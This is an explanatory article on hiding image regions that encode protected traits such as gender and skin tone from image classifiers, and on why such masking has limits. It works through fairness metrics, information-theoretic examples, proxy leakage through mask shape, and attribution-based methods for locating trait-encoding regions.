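# Removing image regions that encode protected traits from image classifiers, and the limits of doing so

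## Image classifiers, protected traits and the idea of hiding them

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of categories, such as "blond" and "not blond" for a portrait or "malignant" and "benign" for a photograph of a mole. The category it must predict is called the target. Pictures of people also contain information about characteristics such as skin colour, gender, race and age. A characteristic that a decision should not depend on is called a protected trait, or a "sensitive attribute" in many papers.

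Classifiers often make more mistakes for one group of people than for another. Some remedies hide the parts of the image that reveal the protected trait. A developer or a second program selects a region, which can be any set of pixels, and records it in a map called a mask. Software then blanks out, distorts or replaces those pixels before the classifier receives the image. Developers hope that a classifier without access to the trait will treat everyone alike.

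### How a classifier learns

An image classifier is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Developers train it on pictures labeled with the right answer. In each round of training, the classifier makes predictions for a batch of pictures, a formula called the loss measures how far those predictions are from the labels, and an algorithm shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. After many thousands of rounds, the developers test the classifier on pictures not used in training. Because the loss depends only on predictions and labels, not on which pixels the predictions are based on, the classifier can learn to use any pattern that lowers the loss.

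Most classifiers in this field are either convolutional networks or vision transformers. A convolutional network slides small filters across the picture, so it combines information from distant parts only in later layers. The vision transformer, which *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied to image classification, cuts the picture into square patches, typically 16 by 16 pixels, so a picture of 224 by 224 pixels gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches. The model turns each patch into a list of numbers, adds a code for its position, and puts one extra list, the class token, at the start of the sequence. Each layer then applies attention, which computes how much weight each patch should give every other patch and mixes in their contents accordingly. Any patch can therefore influence any other from the first layer on. The model makes its final prediction from the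 class token alone, which by then has drawn on the whole picture.

A network's design affects how part of an image can be hidden from it. A convolutional network needs a complete grid of pixels, so the hidden region has to be filled with something, while a transformer can run with some of its patches missing. In *SpurLens*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) tried both approaches on a photograph of a howler monkey. When they blacked out the monkey and asked the model Qwen2-VL whether anything was wrong with the picture, it described an animal's silhouette floating in the air. When they dropped the patches instead, it described an ordinary scene of branches and leaves. This is only one illustration, but the blacked-out region plainly still contained information about the monkey through its shape.

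### Hair colour and gender in CelebA

CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs with labels for attributes such as blond hair and gender. Researchers often train a classifier on it to predict hair colour and treat gender as the protected trait. *ExMap* (2024) lists how the 162,770 training pictures divide:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Not blond | 71,629 | 66,874 |
| Blond | 22,880 | 1,387 |

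About 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond, and 94% of the blond people are women. Lipstick therefore helps predict the hair-colour label, although it has nothing to do with hair. Such a cue is called a shortcut because it correlates with the target in the training data but is not part of what defines the target, so it fails in data where that correlation does not hold.

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) found that a standard convolutional network classified 94.8% of the test pictures correctly, but only 41.1% in the worst of the four groups, which in this task is typically the blond men. On the training pictures, the same network was at least 99.9% accurate in every group, so it had fitted the few blond men it trained on but still failed on new ones. Blond men make up only 180 of the 19,962 test pictures, so getting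 every one of them wrong would lower overall accuracy by less than one percentage point.

The CelebA shortcut comes from training on CelebA's labels, and a model without that training need not have it. Hosseini and colleagues asked Qwen2-VL, a general model that answers questions about pictures, whether the person in each picture had blond hair. It was right for 96.6% of blond men and 98.3% of blond women. They note that the labels are noisy, and that people could not determine the hair colour in many of the disputed pictures either. Such models still have other shortcuts. For example, Llama-3.2 recognised 96% of fire hydrants in street scenes but 83% of those in unusual places such as a warehouse.

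### Three measures of unequal treatment

Suppose a hair-colour classifier processes photographs of 100 women and 100 men, with these (invented) results:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Blond, classified as blond | 36 | 4 |
| Blond, classified as not blond | 4 | 6 |
| Not blond, classified as blond | 12 | 9 |
| Not blond, classified as not blond | 48 | 81 |

The demographic parity gap is the difference between groups in how often the classifier makes the positive prediction, here "blond". The classifier labels 48% of women and 13% of men blond, so the gap is 35 percentage points.

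The equalised odds gap compares error rates between groups. The true positive rate is the share of blond people whom the classifier labels blond. It is 90% for women (36 of 40) and 40% for men (4 of 10), a difference of 50 points. The false positive rate is the share of people who are not blond but are labelled blond. It is 20% for women (12 of 60) and 10% for men (9 of 90), a difference of 10 points. Qiang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness-aware Vision Transformer via Debiased Self-Attention*, average the two differences, which gives a gap of 30 points here. Qwen2-VL's gap on CelebA is about 4 points by the same formula.

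The accuracy gap is the difference in the share of correct answers between women and men. The classifier is right for 84 women and 85 men, a gap of 1 point. It misses six in ten blond men, yet it would look fair to someone who checked only accuracy.

Demographic parity has the opposite weakness, since a perfect classifier would label 40 women and 10 men blond and so have a gap of 30 points. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, raise this objection and add that a lender could close the gap by accepting qualified applicants from one group and the same share of unqualified applicants from the other. They proposed equalised odds instead, which requires the prediction to be independent of the trait among people with the same true target. A perfect classifier always meets this criterion. Bian and You (2025), in *Fairness Research For Machine Learning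 Should Integrate Societal Considerations*, list twenty fairness measures and note that existing measures often conflict, so a method that closes one gap may leave another open.

### Measuring skin colour

CelebA's gender label has two values. Skin colour is continuous, and somebody has to decide how to measure it and where to cut.

The Fitzpatrick scale, the oldest in common use, comes from dermatology and sorts people into six types by how their skin reacts to ultraviolet light. Shah, Sankhe and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Impact of Skin Tone Label Granularity on the Performance and Fairness* that the scale does not strictly measure skin tone, because a person's type stays the same when they tan. Its first version had no categories for dark skin, and its categories are still coarser for dark skin than for light skin. The Monk scale, which Google designed with the sociologist Ellis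 Monk and released in 2022, has ten colour swatches and covers dark skin more fully.

The Individual Typology Angle (ITA) needs no human judge. It uses a standard colour space in which L is lightness, from 0 to 100, and b runs from blue to yellow:

ITA = arctan((L − 50) / b) × 180/π

Higher angles mean lighter skin. *True to Tone?* (2026) gives the usual cut-offs for six classes, from lightest to darkest: above 55°, 41° to 55°, 28° to 41°, 10° to 28°, −30° to 10°, and below −30°. Skin with L = 65 and b = 15 has an angle of 45° and falls in the second-lightest class. If a dimmer photograph of the same skin lowers L to 55 but doesn't change b, the angle drops to 18°, which is two classes darker.

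Lighting makes skin tone hard to judge outside the laboratory. Matias, Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *Skin Tone in the Wild*, warn that a person with the darkest Monk tone can look like tone 3 under strong light. They also warn that ITA makes systematic errors because it leaves out the red-green axis. Human annotators often disagree on the exact tone too. When they rated 1,000 people on the Monk scale, pairs of annotators chose the same tone 38.8% of the time, though their choices were within one tone 88% of the time.

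None of these scales measures race. Race is a social classification whose boundaries differ between societies, while a photograph records only appearance. People of one race can also have very different skin tones. *Skin Deep* (Barrett, Chen and Zhang, 2023) reviewed 50 computer-vision papers that annotated skin tone and found that a significant number conflated it with race. The distinction matters for region removal because hiding skin colour leaves facial features and hair visible.

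The number of bins also changes the gap that researchers report. Paxton, Aslansefat and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Skin Color Bias in Skin Lesion Classification*, trained four kinds of network to separate benign from malignant lesions on two public datasets. They masked out the lesion, measured the ITA of the remaining skin, and compared the networks' performance first across three skin-tone groups and then across six. Every gap grew, for every network and on both datasets. On average the accuracy gap rose from 10.4 to 16.6 points and the equalised odds gap from 22.9 to 31.0. (Their equalised odds figures are never below the larger of the two rate differences, so they cannot be the average computed above, and the two should not be compared directly.)

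Some of this growth is arithmetic. Suppose three groups have accuracies of 85%, 80% and 75%, a gap of 10 points between best and worst. Splitting the last group into equal halves with accuracies of 80% and 70% raises the gap to 15 points, though the classifier hasn't changed. A group's accuracy is an average over its parts, so splitting it can widen the gap or leave it unchanged. Chance also adds to the growth. Paxton and colleagues suspect that a few mistakes in very small groups explain why one performance gap rose by 33 to 42 points on one dataset. The larger gaps therefore don't prove that six groups are the right choice. They do show that a gap means little unless the number of groups is reported with it, and that a method can look fairer simply because its evaluation used fewer groups.

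### Fairness through blindness

An old response to unequal treatment is to keep the trait out of the decision. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) calls this "fairness through blindness" and explains that it fails because other data also encode the trait. Deleting the "sex" field from a Facebook profile does little to hide the user's sex if months of online activity remain. Similarly, a bank can discriminate by race without asking about it if it refuses loans to certain neighbourhoods, a practice known as redlining. Hardt and colleagues reject the same idea for the same reason, but call it "fairness through unawareness". A feature that can stand in for the trait is called a proxy, and Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, stress that several features can together form a proxy, as in a browsing history.

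A developer can at least delete the gender column from a table of applicants, but hiding gender from an image classifier means choosing which pixels to remove from each photograph.

Burns, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Women also Snowboard*, did this early on, though with a different aim. Programs that write captions for photographs often guessed a person's gender from the surroundings and wrote "man" whenever there was a snowboard. The researchers wanted the program to take gender from the person or else write "person"; they were not trying to hide gender from it. They copied each training picture and filled the outline of the person with the picture's average colour. On these copies they added a penalty equal to the difference between the probabilities of "woman" and "man", which is zero when the two are equal. On the intact pictures, a second penalty was lower when the program chose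 the correct gender with confidence.

The share of captions with the wrong gender fell from 12.8% to 7.0%, and for pictures of women from 34.1% to 13.0%. Part of the gain came from captions that avoided gender, which became more common for both sexes, and the share of men correctly called men dropped from 75% to 59%. With the person covered, the finished program still wrote "man" about twice as often as "woman". That alone does not prove that the background reveals gender, because the data contained roughly three men for every woman, and a program relying only on that ratio would also write "man" more often.

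### The argument for removing regions

The case for using such masks to make a classifier fair rests on five steps:

1. The protected trait sits in particular regions of the image.
2. A person or an algorithm can find those regions.
3. Removing them leaves the target intact.
4. A classifier that does not receive those regions cannot use the trait.
5. A classifier that cannot use the trait is fair.

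Papers seldom state the chain explicitly. Qiang and colleagues come close by assuming that every image splits into "spurious" features that correlate strongly with the trait, such as eye shadow and red lips, and "real" features that correlate with the target, such as hair.

Some traits are more confined to particular image regions than others. Skin colour around a mole has an obvious location, but gender in a face does not. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) ranks gender as arguably the most complex of the misleading cues it examines, because recognising it means weighing many small features that may not indicate either gender on their own. Any precise claim about which regions encode a trait also needs a definition of what it means for pixels to encode one.

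Image regions that encode protected traits are hard to find even where they exist. Qiang and colleagues call the automatic search computationally intractable and note that marking every image by hand does not scale to large datasets, so practical methods rely on approximations.

Image regions that encode a protected trait can be removed without losing information about the target only if the trait and the target are encoded in different pixels. In the CelebA task they overlap, because long hair suggests that the person is a woman, and the hair is also the only region that shows hair colour.

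The old objection to blindness applies to masking too. A classifier may still be able to use a protected trait after the image regions that show it are removed, because clothing or the background may serve as a proxy.

The last step joins two different kinds of claim. Removing a region changes what a classifier can base its predictions on, but the demographic parity, equalised odds and accuracy gaps depend only on predictions, targets and group membership. The same predictions give the same gaps, whichever pixels the classifier used. A lesion classifier with no information about skin colour could still miss more cancers in dark-skinned patients if those cancers look different and are rare in the training data.

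Knowing the trait can even help make a classifier's performance more equal across groups. Shah and colleagues trained lesion classifiers on equally many pictures from three Fitzpatrick groups and measured AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random malignant case above a random benign one. Even with this balance, AUC ranged from 0.83 for the lightest skin to 0.93 for the darkest. Using a separate classifier for each group, which requires knowing the patient's group at the time of diagnosis, reduced the gap between the best- and worst-served groups from 0.10 to 0.06. The experiment was small, with 165 training pictures per classifier and 50 test pictures per group, and only the improvement for the lightest group was statistically significant.

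## What it means for a region to encode a trait

A region of an image encodes a protected trait if its pixels help to predict the trait, even if the region doesn't depict it. If the women in a dataset posed in front of a brick wall and the men in front of a hedge, a patch of brick encodes gender, though only in that dataset. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) formally defines encoding for a model's internal representation, which encodes a property if the mutual information between the two exceeds some threshold above zero. The same definition works for regions.

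### Information in bits

Mutual information builds on entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If the values of a trait S have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, its entropy is

H(S) = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

The unit is the bit. A trait that divides people into two equal groups has an entropy of 1 bit, the uncertainty of a coin toss. If 90% of people belong to one group, the entropy is only 0.47 bits, because a guess is usually right. The mutual information between the trait and a region R is the average amount by which seeing the region reduces this uncertainty:

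I(S; R) = H(S) − H(S | R)

Here H(S | R) is the average uncertainty about S that remains once R is known. Mutual information is zero if the region and the trait are statistically independent and equals H(S) if the region always reveals the trait.

In the CelebA training pictures, for example, 58% of the people are women, so gender has an entropy of 0.98 bits. Among blond people, 94% are women and the entropy is 0.32 bits. Among the others, 52% are women and the entropy is almost exactly 1 bit. The average, weighted by the size of the two groups, is 0.90 bits, so the hair-colour label carries about 0.08 bits of information about gender. Any region that shows whether the hair is blond carries at least as much.

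Those 0.08 bits do not make the best guess more accurate. Women are the majority in both hair groups, so the best guess is "woman" with or without the label, and it is right 58% of the time. The label still helps rank people by how likely they are to be women, with an AUC of 0.61. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, explain that mutual information sets upper and lower limits on the best achievable accuracy but does not determine it. Computing mutual information for whole images takes a great deal of computation, so researchers usually train a probe instead, a separate classifier trained to predict the trait. A probe's accuracy can stay at the baseline even when the region encodes the trait. Ceccon and colleagues use AUC to measure the strength of proxies, based on how well a classifier predicts the trait from all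 the other features jointly.

Averages can also hide a cue that identifies a few people with certainty. Suppose two groups are equally large, and a certain head covering appears in 2% of the pictures of one group and never in the other. The mutual information is about 0.01 bits, yet the covering reveals the group of everyone who wears it. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026), a paper on lending, therefore tests the most revealing value of a feature instead of the average. A fixed cut-off, such as 95% certainty about the group, would be much harder to reach for small groups. To reach 95% certainty, a value must be 19 times as common among members as among non-members if the group makes up half the population, but about 614 times as common if the group makes up 3%. Sharma keeps this ratio the same for every group and lets the cut-off vary.

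### Repeated and combined information

What a developer achieves by hiding one region depends on what the other regions contain. Hamman and Dutta (2024), in *A Unified View of Group Fairness Tradeoffs Using Partial Information Decomposition*, use a method that divides the information in two features A and B into four parts, none of them negative:

I(S; A, B) = unique to A + unique to B + redundant + synergistic

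When two features carry information about a trait, unique information is available from only one of them. Redundant information is available from either, as when a zip code and a county both reveal something about race. Synergistic information is available only when the two are combined. For example, single digits of a zip code may reveal nothing about race even though the whole code reveals a lot. *Towards Formalizing Spuriousness of Biased Datasets Using Partial Information Decomposition* (2024) estimates how much of each kind the foreground and background of pictures carry about the target, rather than about a protected trait.

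For the repeated case, let the trait S be a fair coin toss. Patch A always equals S, and patch B equals S 90% of the time. Together they carry 1 bit of information about S, all of which is available from A alone. If a developer masks A, patch B still provides 0.53 bits, so masking removes only the 0.47 bits that were unique to A. The best guess of S is then right 90% of the time instead of 100%.

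If patch A is hidden, a classifier can still output B. It then makes the positive prediction for 90% of the people with S = 1 and 10% of those with S = 0, which is a demographic parity gap of 0.8. A classifier that outputs A has a gap of 1, the largest possible. Hiding patch A, which shows the trait perfectly, therefore reduces the gap by only a fifth.

Hardt and colleagues call such copies redundant encodings. *Fairness Through Awareness* also uses the term, and adds that these encodings can have a discriminatory effect even if nobody knows about them. It cites an informal study that used the sexual preferences of a man's male friends to predict whether he was interested in men. A developer who masks every region known to show a trait does not know which copies remain.

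The combined case is different. Let A be a random bit, and let B be A XOR S, which means that B equals A when S is 0 and differs from A when S is 1. Four combinations are equally likely:

| S | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

A is 1 in one of the two rows with S = 0 and in one of the two rows with S = 1, so it carries no information about S. The same is true of B. But comparing the two patches reveals S with certainty, so together they carry 1 bit. A search that scores patches one at a time would miss both, although masking either one would remove the whole bit. Information repeated across patches is easy to find with such a search but hard to remove, because every copy must be masked.

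Photographs contain milder versions of this pattern. A brown patch of skin could be dark skin in bright light or lighter skin in shade. The wall behind the person provides little information about their skin colour but a lot about the lighting, so the two patches together remove much of the ambiguity. A search would have to test more than single patches to rule out such combinations, and a picture with 196 patches has 19,110 pairs and about 10⁵⁹ subsets.

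A simple probe can also miss information carried by a combination of bits. A linear probe, which adds up a weighted score for each bit and applies a cut-off, can classify at most three of the table's four rows correctly, however much data it trains on. A failed probe therefore does not prove that the trait is absent.

A third problem is that many weak cues can together reveal a trait. Imagine 101 patches, each of which predicts an evenly split binary trait correctly 60% of the time, with independent errors. Each patch carries only 0.03 bits of information about the trait, so a developer who masks every patch above 0.05 bits would mask none. Yet a majority vote of the patches would be right 98% of the time. Real patches overlap in what they show, so their errors are not independent and a vote would gain less. Still, a trait like gender, which is reflected in many small features of a face,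 can be strongly encoded in the picture even if each patch encodes it only weakly.

### A limit on what the output can reveal

However the information is distributed, masking does put a ceiling on what a classifier's prediction Ŷ can reveal about the trait. The ceiling follows from the data processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory:

I(S; Ŷ) ≤ I(S; visible pixels and mask)

Processing data cannot add information about the person it describes. Anyone who has the visible pixels and the mask could run the classifier themselves, so its output would give them no new evidence about the trait. The inequality holds for every classifier, whatever its size or training, as long as the classifier receives nothing else about the person, such as a patient record. With patch A hidden in the repeated case, no classifier's output can carry more than 0.53 bits about S, and the classifier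 that outputs B reaches this limit.

The same reasoning limits the demographic parity gap when the two groups are equally large. Suppose someone guesses the trait from the output alone, choosing S = 1 whenever the prediction is positive. If positive predictions are more common among people with S = 1, this guess is right with probability (1 + gap) / 2. It cannot be right more often than the best guess from the masked picture, so

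gap ≤ 2 × best accuracy − 1

If the best possible guess of the trait from the masked picture is right 90% of the time, the gap is at most 0.8. At 60% it is at most 0.2, and at 50% it is zero. Nobody knows the best possible accuracy for real pictures. A probe that is right 60% of the time shows only that the best accuracy is at least 60%, so it does not guarantee a gap of at most 0.2.

A ceiling also doesn't predict what a classifier will do. If a classifier labels everyone "not blond", its output carries no information about gender, however much the picture contains. More generally, *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* shows formally that a probe may be able to read a property from a model's internal representation even though changing that property never changes the model's output.

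### The mask as a clue

The inequality includes the mask because the mask's shape and position may depend on the person. For example, a mask that follows the outline of someone's hair is larger for people with long hair, so its size is a clue to their gender even after the pixels under it are filled with grey. A mask that covers the same pixels in every picture carries no information about the person.

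Rong and colleagues describe an extreme case, a task in which a classifier has to decide whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. Software that blanks out the object leaves a blank area in the same place, and a newly trained classifier can get the answer from that. They separate the two sources of information with an identity, given here for a trait S instead of the target:

I(S; masked image) = I(S; masked image | mask) + I(S; mask) − I(S; mask | masked image)

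The first term on the right is the information about the trait that the picture adds once the mask is known. The second is the information in the mask alone. The third subtracts the part of the mask's information that cannot be recovered from the masked image. If software fills the hidden area with one conspicuous colour, the mask is visible, so the third term is zero and the masked image keeps all the mask's information. With this fill, if the trait determines which side the object appears on and affects nothing else in the picture, the three terms are 0, 1 and 0 bits, and the masked image still reveals the trait completely.

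Rong and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. They used several attribution methods, which score each pixel by how much it contributed to a model's output, to make masks marking the highest-scoring pixels. Then they trained a network on the masks alone, without any pixel values. With one of the methods, the network reached an accuracy of almost 80%, against 85% for a network trained on the full pictures. The masks depended on the category, as expected, since they came from a model that was predicting it. A developer who locates "gender regions" by applying an attribution method to a gender classifier makes masks in much the same way, so those masks will probably depend on gender.

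*Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) proves that, when the target has no noise, a mask can encode it just by which single feature it shows. For example, a program that hid the top left corner of women's photos and the top right corner of men's would reveal each person's gender by the mask's position, without showing a face.

This loophole also limits methods with strict guarantees. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (2025) presents a model that selects regions in a first stage and makes its prediction in a second stage, which is guaranteed to use only pixels from those regions. However, the first stage has access to the whole image, so its selection can still depend on the hidden pixels.

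According to *Information-Bottleneck Approach to Salient Region Discovery* (2019), an ideal mask would have a shape and location independent of the category. The same standard makes sense for a protected trait, so that the mask itself reveals less about it. A developer could, for example, cover everyone's hair with the same large rectangle. However, *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) warns that a mask shaped differently from the region it covers may hide areas that should stay visible, and that a rectangle may itself suggest a category such as "box" or "crate".

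Rong and colleagues instead make the mask harder to detect. They replace each hidden pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours and add a little noise. A network trained to spot replaced pixels made almost no mistakes when the fill was a single colour, but many more with this method. Dropping patches from a vision transformer needs no fill, and in the howler monkey example it also removed the visible silhouette. But a classifier can still learn from which positions are missing, because every remaining patch keeps its position code.

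### Ignoring a region and ignoring a trait

Masking a region guarantees that the classifier is invariant to the pixels hidden there. If two pictures have the same mask and differ only in those pixels, the classifier receives identical inputs and gives identical outputs. Fairness through blindness also requires that the output would stay the same if the person's trait were different.

For tabular data, the two requirements can coincide. *FairQuant* (Kim, Wang and Wang, 2024) defines a classifier f as individually fair if f(x) = f(x′) for any two inputs x and x′ that differ only in the protected attribute. Its example is a small hiring network that takes an interview score, gender and years of experience. The network is unfair because it accepts a woman with a score of 1 and three years of experience but rejects a man with the same score and experience. Deleting the gender column would satisfy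 the definition, because the two applicants' inputs would become identical. The definition holds all other columns fixed, so it does not detect proxies among them.

Because a picture has no gender column to change, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness Testing of Deep Image Classification with Adequacy Metrics*, define individual fairness for images using a transformation T that moves a picture from one group to another and preserves all other information. A classifier M is individually fair if M(x) = M(T(x)) for every picture x. They build T with CycleGAN, which trains two networks to convert pictures in opposite directions. The training favors realistic results, small changes, and conversions that restore the original picture when reversed. T may alter any part of the picture, including parts that a mask leaves visible.

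In the repeated case, a classifier that outputs B is completely invariant to the hidden patch A but not to S. Flipping S flips both A and B, so the classifier's output changes for every person.

The image definition depends on which features the transformation treats as part of the trait. Long hair and make-up could count as part of gender or as "all other information", and with CycleGAN the division follows implicitly from the differences it learns between two collections of pictures. If it were trained on CelebA's women and men, it might darken blond hair when converting a picture of a woman into one of a man, since so few of the men are blond. A hair-colour classifier whose output correctly changed would then fail the test. *Fairness Through Awareness* avoids transformations and requires similar outputs for people who are similar with respect to the task, but somebody has to define that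 similarity.

### Perfect classifiers and imperfect proxies

Information theory also makes clear why the group measures disagree. *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (2026) states demographic parity as independence between the prediction and the trait; equalised odds requires this only among people with the same target Y. Hamman and Dutta measure violations of the two criteria as I(S; Ŷ) and I(S; Ŷ | Y), and decompose them:

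I(S; Ŷ) = unique to Ŷ + redundant

I(S; Ŷ | Y) = unique to Ŷ + synergistic

The parts describe the information about the trait that the prediction and the target contain. Both criteria penalise information that is in the prediction but not in the target, but only demographic parity also penalises information that the prediction shares with the target.

In one example, the trait is a coin toss, the target equals the trait 90% of the time, and the classifier is perfect. Like any perfect classifier, it meets equalised odds, but it violates demographic parity by 0.53 bits, all of which is redundant information.

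When the target and the trait are correlated, no mask can remove all information about the trait and still allow a perfect prediction of the target. A masked picture that allows a perfect prediction must contain at least as much information about the trait as the target does, which is 0.08 bits on CelebA.

The reverse happens when the lender accepts qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other. Hamman and Dutta analyse the same pattern in hiring. If half of each group is qualified, I(S; Ŷ) is zero but I(S; Ŷ | Y) is 1 bit, because among qualified applicants the decision depends entirely on group. This is the XOR pattern again, with the prediction and the target in place of the two patches.

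Developers who do not know people's traits sometimes use a classifier's best guess instead and make predictions independent of that. Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*, prove with a counterexample that this can fail. They consider two equally large groups whose members have scores between 0 and 1, spread evenly within each of these ranges:

| | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.75 to 1 |
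|---|---|---|---|
| Group + | 80% | 0% | 20% |
| Group − | 0% | 60% | 40% |

The best guess is "+" for scores up to 0.5 and "−" for higher scores, and it is right for 90% of people. To equalise the two guessed groups, the method adds 0.3 to every score up to 0.5 and subtracts 0.2 from every higher score. The adjusted scores in both guessed groups are then spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.8, so they are independent of the guess. But 40% of the people who are really in group + and 60% of those really in group − have adjusted scores below 0.55, so an employer who rejected everyone below 0.55 would still have a demographic parity gap of 20 percentage points. The adjustment fails because the guess misclassifies the highest-scoring fifth of group +, who are not typical of either group.

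Even if a classifier's predictions are independent of the true trait, they can still depend on subgroups within it. *Fairness Through Awareness* gives the example of an advertiser who must reach HIV-positive people at the same rate as everyone else. The advertiser can still target people with AIDS and keep the overall rate equal by reaching fewer people who have HIV but not AIDS. Likewise, a lesion classifier could have equal rates of positive predictions for lighter and darker skin and still treat people with the darkest skin differently.

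## How trait-encoding regions are located

A region can encode a protected trait even if a particular classifier does not use it. In CelebA, for instance, lipstick helps predict gender, but a hair-colour classifier may or may not use it. A developer who wants to hide gender before training has to know which regions could reveal it, because a new classifier may learn to use any of them, whereas checking a finished classifier requires knowing which regions it uses. A method suited to one of these tasks can fail at the other.

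Most attribution maps show which pixels a trained model relies on. A developer can compute one for a gender classifier and treat the highest-scoring pixels as the gender regions. The adversarial patch search of Qiang and colleagues also depends on how a trained model responds. But De Coninck, Leroux and Simoens (2024) point out in *Mitigating Bias Using Model-Agnostic Data Attribution* that different networks rely on different pixels, so a map of one network may omit regions that another would use. Their method instead looks for information about the trait in the images themselves.

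### Predicting a trait from single patches

De Coninck and colleagues resize face photographs to 128 by 128 pixels and train a convolutional network on patches of 32 by 32 pixels, a sixteenth of the picture. During training, the network receives only one patch from a random position in each photograph and a learned code for that position, and predicts a trait of the person, such as gender or age. The position code lets it treat a dark patch at the top of the picture, which is probably hair, differently from one in the middle, which is probably skin.

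After the network is trained, the software moves a window across a picture in steps of about two pixels and records the network's confidence at each of roughly 2,000 positions. The main measure of confidence is the entropy of the prediction, with lower entropy meaning higher confidence.

Confidence is a sign of information only if the network is calibrated, meaning that its predictions with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Calibration error is the average difference between confidence and accuracy across bins of predictions with similar confidence, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. If half the predictions have an average confidence of 60% and an accuracy of 58%, and the other half 90% and 84%, the calibration error is 4 points. On FairFace, a collection of faces labelled by race, gender and age, the networks were well calibrated without any correction. Only the age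 predictions became less reliable at high confidence, and few of them reached that level.

For a calibrated network, the mutual information between the trait and the network's output equals the trait's entropy minus the average entropy of the predictions. By the data processing inequality, the patches contain at least that much information about the trait. High average confidence therefore proves that a region encodes the trait, but low confidence doesn't rule this out, because the network may simply be weak.

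This reasoning holds on average but can fail for single pictures. About 15% of CelebA's training pictures show blond hair, so a calibrated network trained on all of them would give an uninformative patch an 85% chance of "not blond", with an entropy of 0.61 bits. A patch that raised the chance of "blond" to 50% would contain evidence of blond hair, but its entropy would be 1 bit, so it would score lower than the uninformative patch. Training on equal numbers of pictures with and without blond hair would avoid this.

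The last step converts patch scores into pixel scores by giving each pixel the average confidence of all the patches that contain it. A pixel near the centre is in more than 200 patches. The averaging blurs the map, because a pixel up to 31 pixels away from a revealing feature, such as an earring, still shares some patches with it. The researchers use both specific maps, each made from one picture, and general maps, which average over many pictures of aligned faces. A mask made from a general map has the advantage of covering the same pixels for everyone.

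### Hiding blond hair from a gender classifier

De Coninck and colleagues tested their maps on CelebA with gender as the target and blond hair as the unwanted cue, the reverse of the usual setup. Their training set contained 3,000 men, none blond, and 3,000 women, 2,000 of them blond, so a classifier could learn to use blond hair to identify women. The test set was balanced for both gender and hair colour.

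The researchers either greyed out the pixels that scored highest for blond hair or added random noise to them. They also trained a classifier on an equally large set in which hair colour was balanced, or nearly so, since CelebA has too few blond men. General noise on the highest-scoring 30% of pixels gave these accuracies:

| Training pictures | Men | Women | Everyone | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
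| Biased | 64% | 90% | 77% | 26 points |
| Biased, with noise | 72% | 78% | 75% | 9 points |
| Balanced | 80% | 85% | 83% | 5 points |

(The paper gives a gap of 9 points for noise, although its rounded accuracies differ by 6.)

The noise closed most of the gap, but more by lowering accuracy for women than by raising it for men. Balanced data mainly helped the men, and overall accuracy was 8 points higher than with noise. One likely reason is that noise over the hair hides not only its colour, the unwanted cue, but also its length and style, which help to recognise women of any hair colour.

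De Coninck and colleagues repeated the test with eyeglasses, smiling and hats as the unwanted cue, and listed four variants of masking for each cue. The gap shrank in 15 of the 16 cases, and women's accuracy also fell in 15. Greying out eyeglasses with specific maps worked best, cutting the gap from 21 to 5 points and raising overall accuracy by 3. However, the researchers tried several cut-offs for how many pixels to hide and tabulated only the most successful for each cue and variant, which ranged from the top 5% of pixels to the top 40%. A developer who had to choose a cut-off in advance could expect smaller gains.

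The experiments did not cover the reverse case, in which noise hides gender from a hair-colour classifier. Hiding gender would probably be harder, because the evidence for it is spread over much of the face.

### Gradients and removal

The attribution map that takes the least computation for a trained classifier is a gradient map. It shows how quickly the output would change with a slight change in each pixel, and one backward pass computes it for all pixels. Integrated gradients refines this by starting from a neutral image, usually a black one, and changing it step by step into the real one. It averages each pixel's gradient along the way and multiplies the average by the pixel's total change. The resulting scores add up to the difference between the classifier's outputs for the two images. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, notes that some researchers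 use this sum as a test of quality, and that methods built to satisfy it pass trivially.

Grad-CAM, a popular method for convolutional networks, uses a late layer instead of the pixels. Each channel of that layer is a coarse grid of responses to some pattern. Grad-CAM weights each channel by its average gradient, sums the channels and sets negative totals to zero.

Occlusion is a more direct method that covers a region and measures how much the output changes. However, the cover itself can change the output. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out random 16-by-16 patches in photographs of objects and animals. A convolutional network increasingly predicted "maze", "crossword puzzle" or "carton", and once a quarter of the picture was black, its predictions were mostly unrelated to the original content. A vision transformer that dropped the same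 patches continued to predict related classes. Training the convolutional network on pictures with missing patches greatly reduced the problem.

The choice of fill also affects attribution maps. Jain and colleagues used LIME, which switches many combinations of regions on and off and estimates each region's contribution from the outputs. They computed LIME maps with eight different fill colours. For the convolutional network, the top regions under two colours agreed hardly more than random selections would. This instability matters when maps are turned into masks, and CAMEO, a method for skin-lesion classifiers, includes a stability screen.

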